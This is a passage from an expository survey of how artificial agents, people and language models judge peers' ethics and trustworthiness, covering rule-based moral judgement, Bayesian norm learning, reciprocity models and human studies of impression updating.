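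An agent also needs a theory of the right, which it uses to decide what to do when morality, desires and abilities conflict. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple. Some philosophers would accept this theft under a theory of the right, even though theft may be immoral under a theory of the good. The agent works out which actions are possible, which would satisfy its desires and which are moral, and then applies ethical principles to these judgments. One principle might approve an action only if it meets all three conditions. An agent with several principles ranks them and uses the lower ones to break ties left by the higher ones.

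*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Robin Hood, who wants to help the poor and to court Marian. Robin has a moral rule in favour of giving to the poor and no rule about courtship. Courting Marian is unethical if there is a poor peasant he could help, but acceptable otherwise. A judge who doesn't know what else Robin could have done may therefore reach the wrong verdict.

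To judge a peer, an agent works out which actions would have been right and checks whether the peer's action is among them. In a blind judgement, the agent uses only its own beliefs, desires and rules. Suppose Little John gives money to Peter. Robin doesn't count this among the right actions, so he judges Little John unethical. When Robin judges again using Little John's beliefs, including that Peter is poor, he finds the gift ethical. In a fully informed judgement, Robin would also use Little John's desires, rules and principles to check whether Little John follows his own ethics.

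### From judgements to trust

The judge combines its verdicts on a peer's actions into an image of the peer's ethics:

image = importance of the actions that conform / importance of all the actions judged

An action can count for more because it is recent or has serious consequences. If a trader makes four small trades that conform and a fifth that doesn't, and all five count equally, the trader's image is 4/5, or 0.8. If the fifth counts four times as much as each of the others, the image is 4/8, or 0.5.

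The judge then converts the number into a label: improper, neutral or congruent. Boissier and colleagues mention 0.75 as a possible lower limit for "congruent", but their prototype labels anything from 0.4 up to 0.6 neutral and anything higher congruent. A peer with an image of 0.65 would be congruent in the prototype but not under the stricter limit, and the theory does not specify which limit is right.

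If the label reaches the judge's trust threshold, the judge trusts the peer. The judge's own moral rules can refer to this belief. For example, an agent that values responsibility might delegate tasks only to peers it trusts. An agent can also keep a separate image of a peer for each set of rules, and so trust the peer on honesty but not on the environment.

Unlike the beta reputation score, the image has no prior, so after one observed action it is either 0 or 1. Boissier and colleagues address this by treating judging as an action, so an agent can have moral rules about how it judges others. An agent that values tolerance applies a low standard until it has seen enough actions, and one that values forgiveness gives more weight to recent actions.

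### A simulated asset market

The prototype is a market in which programs trade shares. Some trade at random to keep the market active. The others are ethical agents, which speculate on price trends but check each trade against their values. They have data on what each company does and which certificates it holds. Buying shares in a company with an FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry, supports environmental reporting, which is part of the broader value "environment", so the agents judge the purchase moral. They judge trading shares in a nuclear power producer both moral and immoral.

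The agent has to use its principles to decide the nuclear case. If the price is rising, buying is desirable. An agent whose only principle is to do what is possible, desirable and moral can then buy, but an agent whose only principle has "not immoral" in place of "moral" can't. The second agent will judge the first's purchase to be wrong, even though they share all their values and moral rules.

After each trade, the agents update their images of the traders involved. Suppose the second agent sees a peer buy the certified company seven times and the nuclear producer three times. The peer's image is then 0.7, which is congruent. After two more nuclear purchases, it falls to 7/12, or 0.58, which is neutral. If the second agent's threshold is "congruent", the peer no longer meets it.

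Boissier and colleagues ran the market with three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, and plotted one judge's images of the others. Agents that shared the judge's ethics kept similar scores. Random traders restricted to certain assets stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because the judge considered either all the trades open to them wrong or all of them right. The remaining agents' scores drifted slowly towards a level that depended on their behaviour.

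This shows that the procedure runs and that the images separate agents with different ethics. However, the demonstration used one small market without saboteurs, and it did not measure whether trust led to better decisions or count false exclusions. A random trader, which has no values, can also earn a perfect image if its owner happens to assign it to an approved company. The image measures how well conduct matches the judge's rules, which can be very weak evidence of good intent.

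### Working out which rules apply

These judges start with their rules, but a newcomer to a group may not know its norms, meaning the rules that members expect one another to follow, if nobody has written them down. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that learning norms by watching what the group punishes works badly when most agents comply. It proposes learning from compliant behaviour first, and then extends the method to handle occasional violations.

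Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, assume that a desire belongs to one person while a norm constrains everyone. A stranger who returns a tray in a cafeteria may like returning trays, but if several strangers do it, a norm is a better explanation. If 80 percent of people return their trays where a norm requires it and 20 percent do so elsewhere, each returned tray multiplies the odds of a norm by 4. If the odds start out even, three returned trays raise the probability of a norm to 98 percent, and one abandoned tray then lowers it to 94 percent.

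Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way by giving 200 Americans two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and in the other, a pedestrian drops paper in the street. In both, a bystander either objects or says nothing. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act in these ways with and without a norm or a desire. Tan and Ong used these estimates to set up their models, then compared the models' results with other participants' judgments of whether a norm existed. Participants became less confident in the norm after the violation and more confident again if the bystander objected.

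The best model, in which norms affect both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgements. Two rival models of how norms and desires interact reached 0.93 and 0.91, so the experiment barely separates the three. In the tray story, a model with desires and no norms matched the judgements as closely as the best model. The littering story gives better support for including norms, with correlations of 0.93 for the best model and 0.77 for desires alone.

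Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that learn norms by a similar method. After each observation, an agent updates its probability for every candidate norm:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(norm) × P(actions | norm)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate the last term, the learner assumes that its peers know the norms for certain and plan how to get what they want while obeying them. The learner considers an action more probable the more valuable it would be to such a planner. If a peer that wants apples avoids a tree in someone else's territory, the learner becomes more confident that a norm forbids taking apples from it. With 68 candidate norms there are about 3 × 10^20 possible combinations, so the learner updates its confidence in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one.

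In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents pick apples and clean a river for 300 steps while following five norms. Over 13 runs, the learner had accepted 83 percent of these norms by the end, while earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps. However, only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, so it ended up with roughly four real norms and nine false ones.

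Some of the false norms were variants of real ones, and others arose by coincidence. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that none of them moved around while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and learners concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. A judge that enforced this rule would condemn peers who had done nothing wrong.

The learner also missed a real norm that was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to catch the cleaners first and often failed. The learner treated these failed attempts as evidence that there was no obligation, and after 300 steps it gave the norm an average probability of only 0.4.

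In another experiment, three learners with no established norms to copy watched one another and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose. Agents that judge one another by what the group does can therefore distrust a peer for breaking a pointless rule.

### How well language models learn norms

Language models can state and apply familiar moral rules, so researchers have tested them on arbitrary rules that they can't have seen in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a model in simulated places like a café, where six to ten agents followed a hidden norm, such as which door to use or how to queue. Whenever an agent broke the norm, a red cross appeared on that agent, visible to everyone. After 200 steps, the model had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

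Claude Opus 5 managed this 55 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. For half of the norms, the best human result on each averaged 88 percent.

The models learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this assumption but dropped it only after being punished for a move of its own. If it had been deciding whom to trust, it could have counted all 173 moves against innocent peers. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success rate from 0 to at most 14 percent and barely improved its use of other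 agents' behaviour.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Room* that models also confuse norms with habits. They had a small model join two others discussing exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a tick symbol, and otherwise replied "No response." Newcomers with only a record of past discussions mostly failed. They did better with an added component that edited their messages to fit the norm, though results varied widely between norms.

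When individual peers also had harmless habits, such as using an invented word, the newcomers copied those too. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave peers long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for anything else. The newcomers still copied the habits, and with the strongest editing model, both their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm fell by more than half.

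Li and colleagues got a better result from a similar test. They retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had handled perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. It was stronger than the models Wynn and colleagues tested, and it could see from the red crosses exactly who had offended, while Wynn and colleagues' newcomers had to guess why their peers had gone silent. Neither group asked models to decide whom to trust, but a model that mistakes a habit for a norm could easily distrust an honest peer who lacks the habit.

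### Different rules or broken rules

An agent that knows its own moral rules perfectly can still misread a peer. In Boissier and colleagues' example, Friar Tuck thinks all stealing is immoral, while Little John objects only to stealing from the poor. If Tuck sees Little John rob a rich man, his image of Little John worsens by the same amount as it would if Little John shared Tuck's rule and had broken it out of greed. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't determine whether a bad verdict comes from different moral rules, different principles or a different view of the situation. The model also doesn't account for the peer's intentions.

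The resulting distrust may be one-sided. Tuck never steals, so he also satisfies Little John's rule, and Little John has no reason to distrust him. As when Ana and Ben ignored the rest of their committee, averaging would then bring both to Tuck's view, whether or not his stricter rules were correct.

Agents that infer norms can make the opposite mistake. In an earlier example, a peer altered the record of someone else's vote, and the probability that it was honest fell from 80 percent to 17. That calculation assumed that the group forbids altering records. Suppose the observer instead assumes that the peer is honest, and is 80 percent sure that the rule exists. An honest peer alters a record 1 percent of the time if the rule exists and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't, perhaps to correct typing errors. The likelihood ratio is again 0.05, but now the probability that the rule exists falls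 to 17 percent, and the observer still considers the peer honest.

An observer can avoid both mistakes by remaining uncertain about whether the rule exists and whether the peer is honest. Suppose it assigns each an independent probability of 80 percent, and expects dishonest peers to alter records 20 percent of the time whether or not the rule exists.

| Is there a rule? | Is the peer honest? | Probability before | Chance of altering the record | Probability after |
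|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64 percent | 1 percent | 8 percent |
| Yes | No | 16 percent | 20 percent | 41 percent |
| No | Yes | 16 percent | 20 percent | 41 percent |
| No | No | 4 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |

The probability that the peer is honest is now 49 percent, and so is the probability that the rule exists. The peer may be dishonest and have broken a real rule, or may be honest and have done something permitted. These explanations are equally good, so excluding the peer now would be little better than guessing.

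Other members' reactions can help show whether there is a rule. Suppose a third member objects, which is 60 percent likely if there is a rule and 5 percent likely if there isn't. The probability of the rule rises to 92 percent, and the probability that the peer is honest falls to 22 percent. If instead a second peer is seen altering a record, the rule becomes less plausible, and the first peer's probability of honesty rises to 68 percent.

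Malicious members can manipulate both kinds of evidence. One can object to something harmless to frame a peer, and two saboteurs can each alter a record to convince a newcomer that everyone alters records. Established members are harder to fool in this way. For example, Oldenburg and Tan's experienced agents were certain of their norms in the main experiment, so no number of violations could have changed their beliefs about those norms.

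A fully informed judgement would distinguish Little John from a hypocrite, because the judge would compare his conduct with his own rules. But the judge would need to know those rules, and a peer that has been caught has an incentive to invent lenient ones. The group could ask members to state their rules before they act. A later breach would then contradict the peer's own statement, much as a validator's second vote contradicts its first.

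A peer could still declare lenient rules from the start and keep to them. The others would then have to decide whether they can work with someone with those rules, which is separate from whether the peer is honest. Tuck could reasonably refuse to join Little John in a robbery and still believe his report of how many soldiers are on the road.

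## Agents that value others by inferred good will

An agent can judge a peer by inferring what the peer must care about to act as it does, rather than by comparing its acts with a list of rules, as Friar Tuck does with Little John. Someone who gives up a little so that others gain a lot probably values their welfare, whatever rules that person follows. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. It cares about a peer's welfare to the extent that it believes the peer values others as the Reciprocator does.

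### A weight on welfare, not on opinion

The agent chooses the action that gives it the highest utility:

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij × R_j

R_i is agent i's payoff and R_j is peer j's payoff. B_ij is the probability i assigns to j having the same utility function as i. The sum runs over all of i's peers.

B_ij multiplies what a peer gains or loses, whereas DeGroot's weights multiply the opinion a peer states. Suppose Bob must decide whether a repair crew goes first to Alice's street or to Carl's, and being served first is worth 4 to Alice and 3 to Carl. If Bob's weight is 0.1 for Alice and 0.65 for Carl, he values the options at 0.4 and 1.95 and sends the crew to Carl's street first. Whether he should believe Alice when she reports a burst pipe depends instead on how much she knows and whether she would gain by lying. The B_ij weights also don't have to sum to one, because Bob can care more about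 Alice without caring less about Carl.

A simpler agent would care about everyone a fixed amount. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

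Agents that weighted their own payoff at 0.4 and their partner's at 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95 percent of rounds. Agents that predicted their partner's moves the same way but gave no weight to the partner's payoff almost never cooperated. However, when a caring agent met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and earned 4.99 points less per round.

Better predictions can't protect such an agent from exploitation. If it expects its partner to cooperate, its weighted payoff is 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If it expects its partner to defect, the figures are 3 and 1, so it has even more reason to cooperate. To avoid being exploited, it has to be able to lower the weight.

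### How one refusal changes the weight

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate their agent with a game in which a donor can give up 1 so that another player gains 3, or do nothing. If Bob is a reciprocator and his weight for Alice is w, giving to her is worth 3w − 1 to him and doing nothing is worth 0, so he gives only if w is above 1/3. In general, the weight must exceed the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

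Bob considers three types that Alice might be. A reciprocator has the same utility function as Bob, a selfish agent counts only its own payoff, and an altruist counts everyone's payoff as much as its own. Before he has any evidence, he gives these types probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. His weight for Alice is the probability that she is a reciprocator, so he starts out willing to give.

After each of Alice's acts, Bob updates his beliefs with Bayes' rule:

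P(type | act) ∝ P(act | type, game, Alice's beliefs about Bob) × P(type)

Agents sometimes act by mistake. If the error rate is ε, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assign a probability of 1 − ε to the act that a type would choose, and ε divided by the number of available acts to every other act. With an error rate of 0.1 and two possible acts, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. They add up to 0.95 instead of one, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio.

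Suppose Alice moves first and refuses to give, although Bob has done nothing wrong. A reciprocator or an altruist would refuse here only by mistake.

| Type | Probability before | Chance of refusing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.86 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

Bob's weight for Alice falls from 0.5 to about 0.10, which is well above zero but below the threshold of 1/3, so he stops giving to her. In the earlier example of the altered voting record, someone still had to decide whether a 17 percent chance of honesty was low enough to exclude the peer. Here the payoffs determine the cutoff. Bob would still give up 1 for Alice to receive 11, because the threshold for that gift is only 1/11. Even before her refusal, he would not have given up 2 for her to receive 3.

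Bob would have been more forgiving if Alice had given once before refusing. Her gift would have raised the weight he gives her to 0.65, and the refusal would only have brought it back to 0.5. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance people attach to first impressions. An honest peer is therefore much more likely to be falsely excluded if it makes a mistake on its first turn than if it makes the same mistake on its second.

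### Selfish refusals and justified ones

Suppose Alice is a reciprocator who refused by mistake, and Bob refuses on his turn because she did. If Alice expected every reciprocator to give, she would lower her weight for Bob to 0.10 and stop giving to him. Each would then treat the other's refusals as further evidence of selfishness, and they would probably keep refusing each other because of a single mistake.

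This is why the update includes a peer's beliefs about the observer. Alice knows that her own refusal made her look selfish, and that a reciprocator in Bob's position would refuse to give to her. She therefore puts the probability that he would refuse if he were a reciprocator at 0.9, not 0.05. After the update, she gives a probability of 0.65 that he is a reciprocator, 0.33 that he is selfish and 0.02 that he is an altruist. That is enough for her to give on her next turn. Her gift restores the weight Bob places on her to 0.5, and the quarrel ends after one refusal each.

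Estimating a peer's beliefs can lead to an endless regress. What Bob believes about Alice depends on what he thinks she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Some earlier models stop after a fixed number of levels, but the number of beliefs to track still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by relying on common knowledge. To estimate Bob's beliefs, Alice works out what an outsider would believe after seeing only the events that she and Bob both saw. Bob estimates her beliefs the same way, so both use the same set of shared beliefs.

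This takes little computation if every interaction is private or if everyone sees everything. When group members see different events, an agent may need a separate set of beliefs for every combination of observers, which for ten agents could mean up to 2^10, or 1,024, sets. The method also assumes that people who watched the same event saw the same thing, so it can go wrong when one of them misperceives it.

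### Results in simulated populations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether reciprocators would spread in a simulated population of ten agents that also included selfish agents and altruists. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copied another agent's type, favouring types with high payoffs, or occasionally switched to a random type. A program generated a new game each time the agents played, varying the costs, benefits and number of options. The benefit to the receiver was always greater than the cost to the donor.

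With an error rate of 2.5 percent, selfish agents did best if each pair played only one or two games. With three or more games per pair, reciprocators were the most common type. With nine games per pair, reciprocators did better than selfish agents at error rates below 30 percent.

Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met more than once, provided that the whole group could see enough of the interactions. In these tests, they tolerated action error rates above 20 percent but were much more sensitive to errors of perception. Selfish agents won once observers misperceived 7.5 percent of acts, even though everyone was watching. When an agent gives by mistake, everyone sees the same gift and draws the same conclusion, but an observer who misperceives an act forms different beliefs from everyone else. A refusal that looks justified to one observer may then look selfish to another.

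The researchers also compared the reciprocator with well-known fixed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including always defecting, tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (repeating a move that scored well and otherwise switching). Without the reciprocator, cooperation broke down completely at error rates above 10 percent. Reciprocators remained the most successful type at two to three times that rate. If games were very short or errors too frequent, agents that always defected won whether or not reciprocators were present.

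These results are strong, but the reciprocator had an advantage that no real agent would have. As Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain, its initial beliefs included every type of agent in the tournament. They found that changing the initial probability of 0.5 made little difference, but this doesn't show what would happen if a peer's true type were missing from those beliefs.

### Motives missing from the list

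Suppose a saboteur alternates between giving and refusing, beginning with a gift. Bob's weight for the saboteur rises to 0.65, falls to 0.5, and keeps alternating between these values. It never drops below 1/3, so Bob always gives. If each has two turns as donor, the saboteur gives up 1 and receives 6, a net gain of 5. Bob gives up 2 and receives 3, a net gain of 1. Two reciprocators would each have gained 4.

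None of Bob's three hypotheses is a good explanation for a peer that refuses half the time. However, Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. A small change may be enough to fix this case. If Bob also gave a 1 percent probability to a type that gives or refuses at random, his weight for the saboteur would fall below 1/3 after the third refusal.

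Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, and that a few defections would expose a false cooperator. The alternating saboteur shows that their argument depends on which types the observer considers. A saboteur could also behave well except when cheating benefits it, as the malicious forecaster does.

Altruists cause the opposite problem. Reciprocators and altruists both give to a peer in good standing, so Alice's gifts to Bob can never raise his weight for her above 2/3. He learns more by watching how she treats Carl, whom everyone knows to be selfish, because an altruist would give to Carl and a reciprocator would not. If Alice gives to Carl, Bob's weight for her drops from 2/3 to 0.10, and he stops giving to her.

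Bob treats her the same way if she is kind to him after he has refused her without cause. Starting from his initial beliefs, he would put the probability that she is an altruist at 0.86 and again lower his weight to 0.10.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only agents it recognises as its own type. Refusing to help altruists may be useful in an evolving population, since altruists also support selfish agents. But it is a badly flawed way to respond to good intent, because Bob treats an altruist no better than he treats a selfish agent, even though she is less likely to exploit him than anyone else he could meet.

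Many people also fit none of the three types. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) assumes that people care about others according to principles such as loyalty to family, loyalty to a group, returning favours and concern for everyone. The weight someone gives another person is the sum of the weights they give the principles that apply, plus an allowance for personal feelings. Personal feelings aside, if Alice gives 0.3 to family and 0.1 to everyone, her brother gets 0.4 and a stranger gets 0.1.

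An observer who infers these principles can make finer distinctions. If Alice refuses Bob but makes sacrifices for her brother, the observer can conclude that she is loyal to her family, whereas an observer limited to three types might call her selfish. The observer can also use the principles to predict how she would treat a cousin nobody has met.

In the 2017 simulations, a learner watched up to 2,000 decisions by 20 agents in two groups, mostly by its own family and group. It soon worked out their principles but remained very uncertain about the other group's. A real observer with similarly lopsided experience would be more likely to misjudge outsiders.

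*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes people's choices with a utility function that has seven adjustable parameters, and proposes adding recursive reasoning about other people's future choices. A more flexible model can represent more kinds of peer, but an observer generally needs more evidence to tell them apart.

### Copying a peer's conduct

An agent can also learn how a peer behaves without inferring what the peer cares about. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study an agent that estimates how often a peer cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and how often after it has defected. The agent then copies the strategy it considers most probable. If it infers that the peer cooperates 80 percent of the time after cooperation and 10 percent after defection, it does the same. Against the saboteur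 that gives half the time, it would give about half the time too.

Bayesian tit-for-tat starts with a uniform prior over all strategies that respond only to the other player's last move and the current state of a shared resource, which is either rich or poor. A player who cooperates gives the other player ten times what they give up in the rich state, but only twice as much in the poor state. Any defection in the rich state moves the game to the poor state. Patra and colleagues tried three rules for how the resource recovers, in games averaging ten rounds.

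Bayesian tit-for-tat outcompeted 8, 9 or 10 of the 16 deterministic strategies, depending on the rule. It resisted permanent defectors, but unconditional cooperators could invade. One reason is that two Bayesian players sometimes defect against each other. Each tries to learn the other's strategy as if it were fixed, but it isn't, so their beliefs never settle. The Bayesian Reciprocator has an advantage here because its hypotheses about other players include its own type.

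Patra and colleagues also simulated populations that began with only defectors, and found much more cooperation when Bayesian tit-for-tat was available. However, they deliberately left out strategies that play tit-for-tat or always cooperate in the rich state. The result shows that the agent can do well against fairly selfish rivals, but not that it would survive among cooperative ones.

*Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), which introduced Bayesian tit-for-tat in a single game, also considers variants that cooperate more or less often than they expect the peer to. Two Bayesian players with the same beliefs about a peer can differ in whether they keep out rivals, because they act on those beliefs differently.

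### When observers disagree about who is good

Most members of a large group rarely deal with each other directly, so they have to judge peers by how they see them treat others. Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for helping those who have helped others, which makes a good reputation worth having. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) asked whether indirect reciprocity works better when observers allow for mistakes.

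The model has three strategies: always helping, never helping, and helping only people with a good reputation. An observer watches a donor help or refuse someone, then uses Bayes' rule to judge whether the donor is good. Suppose donors who mean to help fail 1 percent of the time, and observers misperceive 1 percent of acts. When the recipient is good, a good donor then appears to refuse about 2 percent of the time and a bad donor 99 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of good to bad after an apparent refusal is about 0.02.

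If half the population is good, a donor seen refusing a good person has a 2 percent probability of being good. If 99 percent of the population is good, the odds are still about 2 to 1 that the donor is good.

In most cases this led to less cooperation than taking every refusal at face value, though it seems fairer. The observer's prior is the share of good people in the whole population, not the donor's own record, so a persistent defector in a mostly good population gets the benefit of the doubt each time. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this by carrying its beliefs about each peer forward, so repeated refusals count against that peer. Morsky and colleagues also point out that cooperation depends on defectors getting low payoffs, which more accurate judgements don't guarantee.

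The effect of Bayesian reasoning depends on the norm that observers use. Under the simplest norm, Scoring, it is good to help anyone and bad to refuse anyone. Observers who take every act at face value gradually ruin the reputations of cooperators who make mistakes, and defectors take over. Bayesian observers overlook some of these mistakes, so cooperation can survive if enough people start out helping only the good. Under Shunning, it is bad either to help a bad person or to refuse them help. Bayesian reasoning gives everyone a bad reputation under this norm, so those who help only the good end up helping nobody.

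Disagreement does the most damage under Stern Judging, a norm under which it is good to refuse to help bad people and bad to help them. Suppose Ana thinks Carla is bad, while Ben thinks she is good. If Dev refuses to help Carla, Ana thinks better of Dev and Ben thinks worse of him. They now disagree about Dev as well, and will disagree about anyone they see refuse to help him.

When observers kept their judgements private, this process continued until cooperators and defectors were equally likely to have a good reputation. People who helped only those with good reputations then helped defectors as much as cooperators, and defectors took over. Bayesian reasoning made no difference to this outcome. When everyone shared public reputations, the same norm could sustain cooperation.

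Simple Standing is more forgiving, because it treats any act towards a bad person as good. Ana and Ben would still disagree about Dev's refusal, but they would both approve if he helped Carla. Cooperation could survive under this norm even when judgements are private.

Morsky and colleagues also gave observers mistaken beliefs about how many people are good. Overestimating the number generally reduced cooperation because people helped more defectors. With public reputations under Simple Standing, slight pessimism could benefit those who helped only the good. Extreme optimism or pessimism destroyed cooperation, since observers who expect everyone to be good, or everyone to be bad, learn almost nothing from what they see.

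## What people and language models do after a partner behaves badly

Morsky and colleagues chose the rules their simulated observers use to judge others, but people and language models already have habits of judgment. Experimenters can measure these habits by having a partner misbehave, then recording how far trust falls and whether it returns.

### Beliefs about good and bad people

One bad act usually changes an impression more than one good act does. A common explanation is that bad acts are more informative, because bad people often behave well while good people seldom behave badly. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) asked whether people still learn differently about good and bad partners when the evidence about both is equally informative.

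Participants watched two "deciders" who repeatedly chose whether to give a stranger additional painful electric shocks for more money. The deciders were really computer programs. The bad one would give an extra shock for about £0.43 and the good one for about £2.40. Participants predicted 50 choices by each decider and saw after each prediction whether they were right. After every third choice, they rated the decider from 0 (nasty) to 100 (nice), and rated their own uncertainty on a similar scale.

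The researchers matched each choice that revealed a lot about the bad decider with one that revealed as much about the good decider, so an ideal Bayesian observer learned about both at practically the same rate.

Siegel and colleagues fitted a learning model to the predictions. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains its central rule, which is roughly:

new belief = old belief + uncertainty × prediction error

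The prediction error is the gap between what the decider did and what the participant expected. If the error is 0.5, a participant with an uncertainty of 0.2 changes their estimate by 0.1, and one with an uncertainty of 0.4 changes it by 0.2. The model also has a volatility setting for how much the participant thinks a decider's character could drift between choices. A participant who allows for more drift stays more uncertain and gives recent choices more weight, as a reputation system does with a stronger forgetting factor.

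In the first study, 38 people learned to tell the deciders apart but were less certain of their beliefs about the bad one. Their average uncertainty was 29 for the bad decider and 21 for the good one. The model's drift variance was typically about 1.5 times as large for the bad decider as for the good one, whereas the ideal observer's was almost the same for both.

An online study of 163 people gave similar results, with an average uncertainty of 33 about the bad decider and 24 about the good one. From one rating to the next, participants changed their opinion of the bad decider by 9.8 points and of the good one by 7.9. In a game afterwards, they also entrusted about twice as much money to the good decider. The researchers had excluded about a third of their recruits because they predicted worse than chance, but the pattern was similar with everyone included. It also held in a third study,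 of 135 people, in which the deciders sometimes acted out of character.

The beta reputation score has no such asymmetry. Its estimate is exactly as uncertain for a peer with 2 good acts and 8 bad ones as for a peer with 8 good and 2 bad.

Surprise doesn't seem to explain the difference. Siegel and colleagues asked 30 other people how most people would choose, and the average answer was close to halfway between the two deciders. The sample was small, but participants who expected better behaviour at the start didn't show a larger asymmetry either.

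In a fourth study, 109 people learned about the deciders' morality and 111 learned about the basketball skills of a strong and a weak player. People were less certain of their impressions of the bad decider than of the good one, but the weak and strong players showed no such difference. When another 189 people learned about both qualities in the same two deciders, who were equally good at basketball, they were also slightly less certain of the bad decider's skill, with an average uncertainty of 28.9 compared with 27.3 for the good decider. Doubts about a peer's intent can therefore make people less certain of its reliability, though the effect here was small.

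### Can people forgive?

Siegel and colleagues suggest that loosely held bad impressions make forgiveness easier, because people can revise them quickly if the person improves. They tested this with 364 people who each watched one decider, initially good or bad, become either kinder or crueller. Participants changed their ratings by an average of 19 points if the decider had started bad and 15 if the decider had started good. This gap was larger when the decider became kinder.

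A ceiling effect may account for part of that. Good deciders were already rated about 80 in the earlier studies, so an improvement could not raise their ratings much. In the same experiment, trust was also harder to regain than to lose. Ratings fell by 22 points on average when behaviour worsened but rose by only 11 when it improved by the same amount.

*A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* (Story, Smith and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation for the asymmetry. In this model, people can come to see someone as wholly good and then blame that person's lapses on circumstances, such as stress. This makes good impressions unusually hard to change, so bad ones needn't be unusually easy to change for the asymmetry to appear. The model reproduces the asymmetry and suggests that most people forgive minor wrongs quickly and major ones slowly. Data from the shock task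 can't show how readily participants made excuses for the deciders. The shocks were also painful but not dangerous, so the prediction about major wrongs is still untested.

*A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues, 2020) found the usual asymmetry in 106 people without borderline personality disorder. It was much weaker in 20 untreated patients, who were more certain about the bad decider and slower to change their minds. This fits with the fact that many people with the disorder find it hard to forgive others. Another 23 patients, who had completed a group therapy programme, were less certain and quicker to learn than the untreated patients. But patients who found the programme unhelpful had left it, so the comparison can't show that the therapy caused the difference.

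Other experiments support the idea that people revise judgements more when they are less certain of them. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports that learning about someone's moral conduct changed judgements based on liking more than liking changed judgements based on conduct, because people were less certain of the judgements based on liking.

It is less clear that people follow a Bayesian rule. In *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2022), 187 people in one experiment and 149 in a second judged a fictional student after each of seven or eight acts. An average that gave extra weight to the first and last acts best fit their judgments of whether he was a bad person. In the second experiment, which mixed good and bad acts, this average fit only slightly better than a Bayesian model.

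This kind of average depends on the order of the acts. Suppose four acts have badness scores of 80, 20, 20 and 80, and the first and last count double. The average is 60. If the same acts occur in the order 20, 80, 80, 20, the average is 40. Multiplying likelihood ratios would give the same result in either order.

People also need contact with a partner to forgive them. In a repeated trust game, a player sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with 8,285 participants. The share that partners returned had by far the largest effect on how players' investments changed. But in 13 studies that manipulated a partner's moral reputation or past trustworthiness, this effect was about a third as strong when players had reason to think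 badly of the partner from the start.

This seems to conflict with the shock task results, where people learned faster about the bad decider. One likely reason is that participants in that task saw every choice the decider made, whereas a player who invests nothing in a partner may never find out what the partner would have returned. If nobody deals with an honest peer again, people won't get the evidence they need to correct a bad opinion of that peer, even if they hold it loosely.

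### Paying to check a teammate

An agent that doubts a peer can often check the peer's work instead of accepting or ignoring it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used the cost of checking to measure how much language models trust their teammates.

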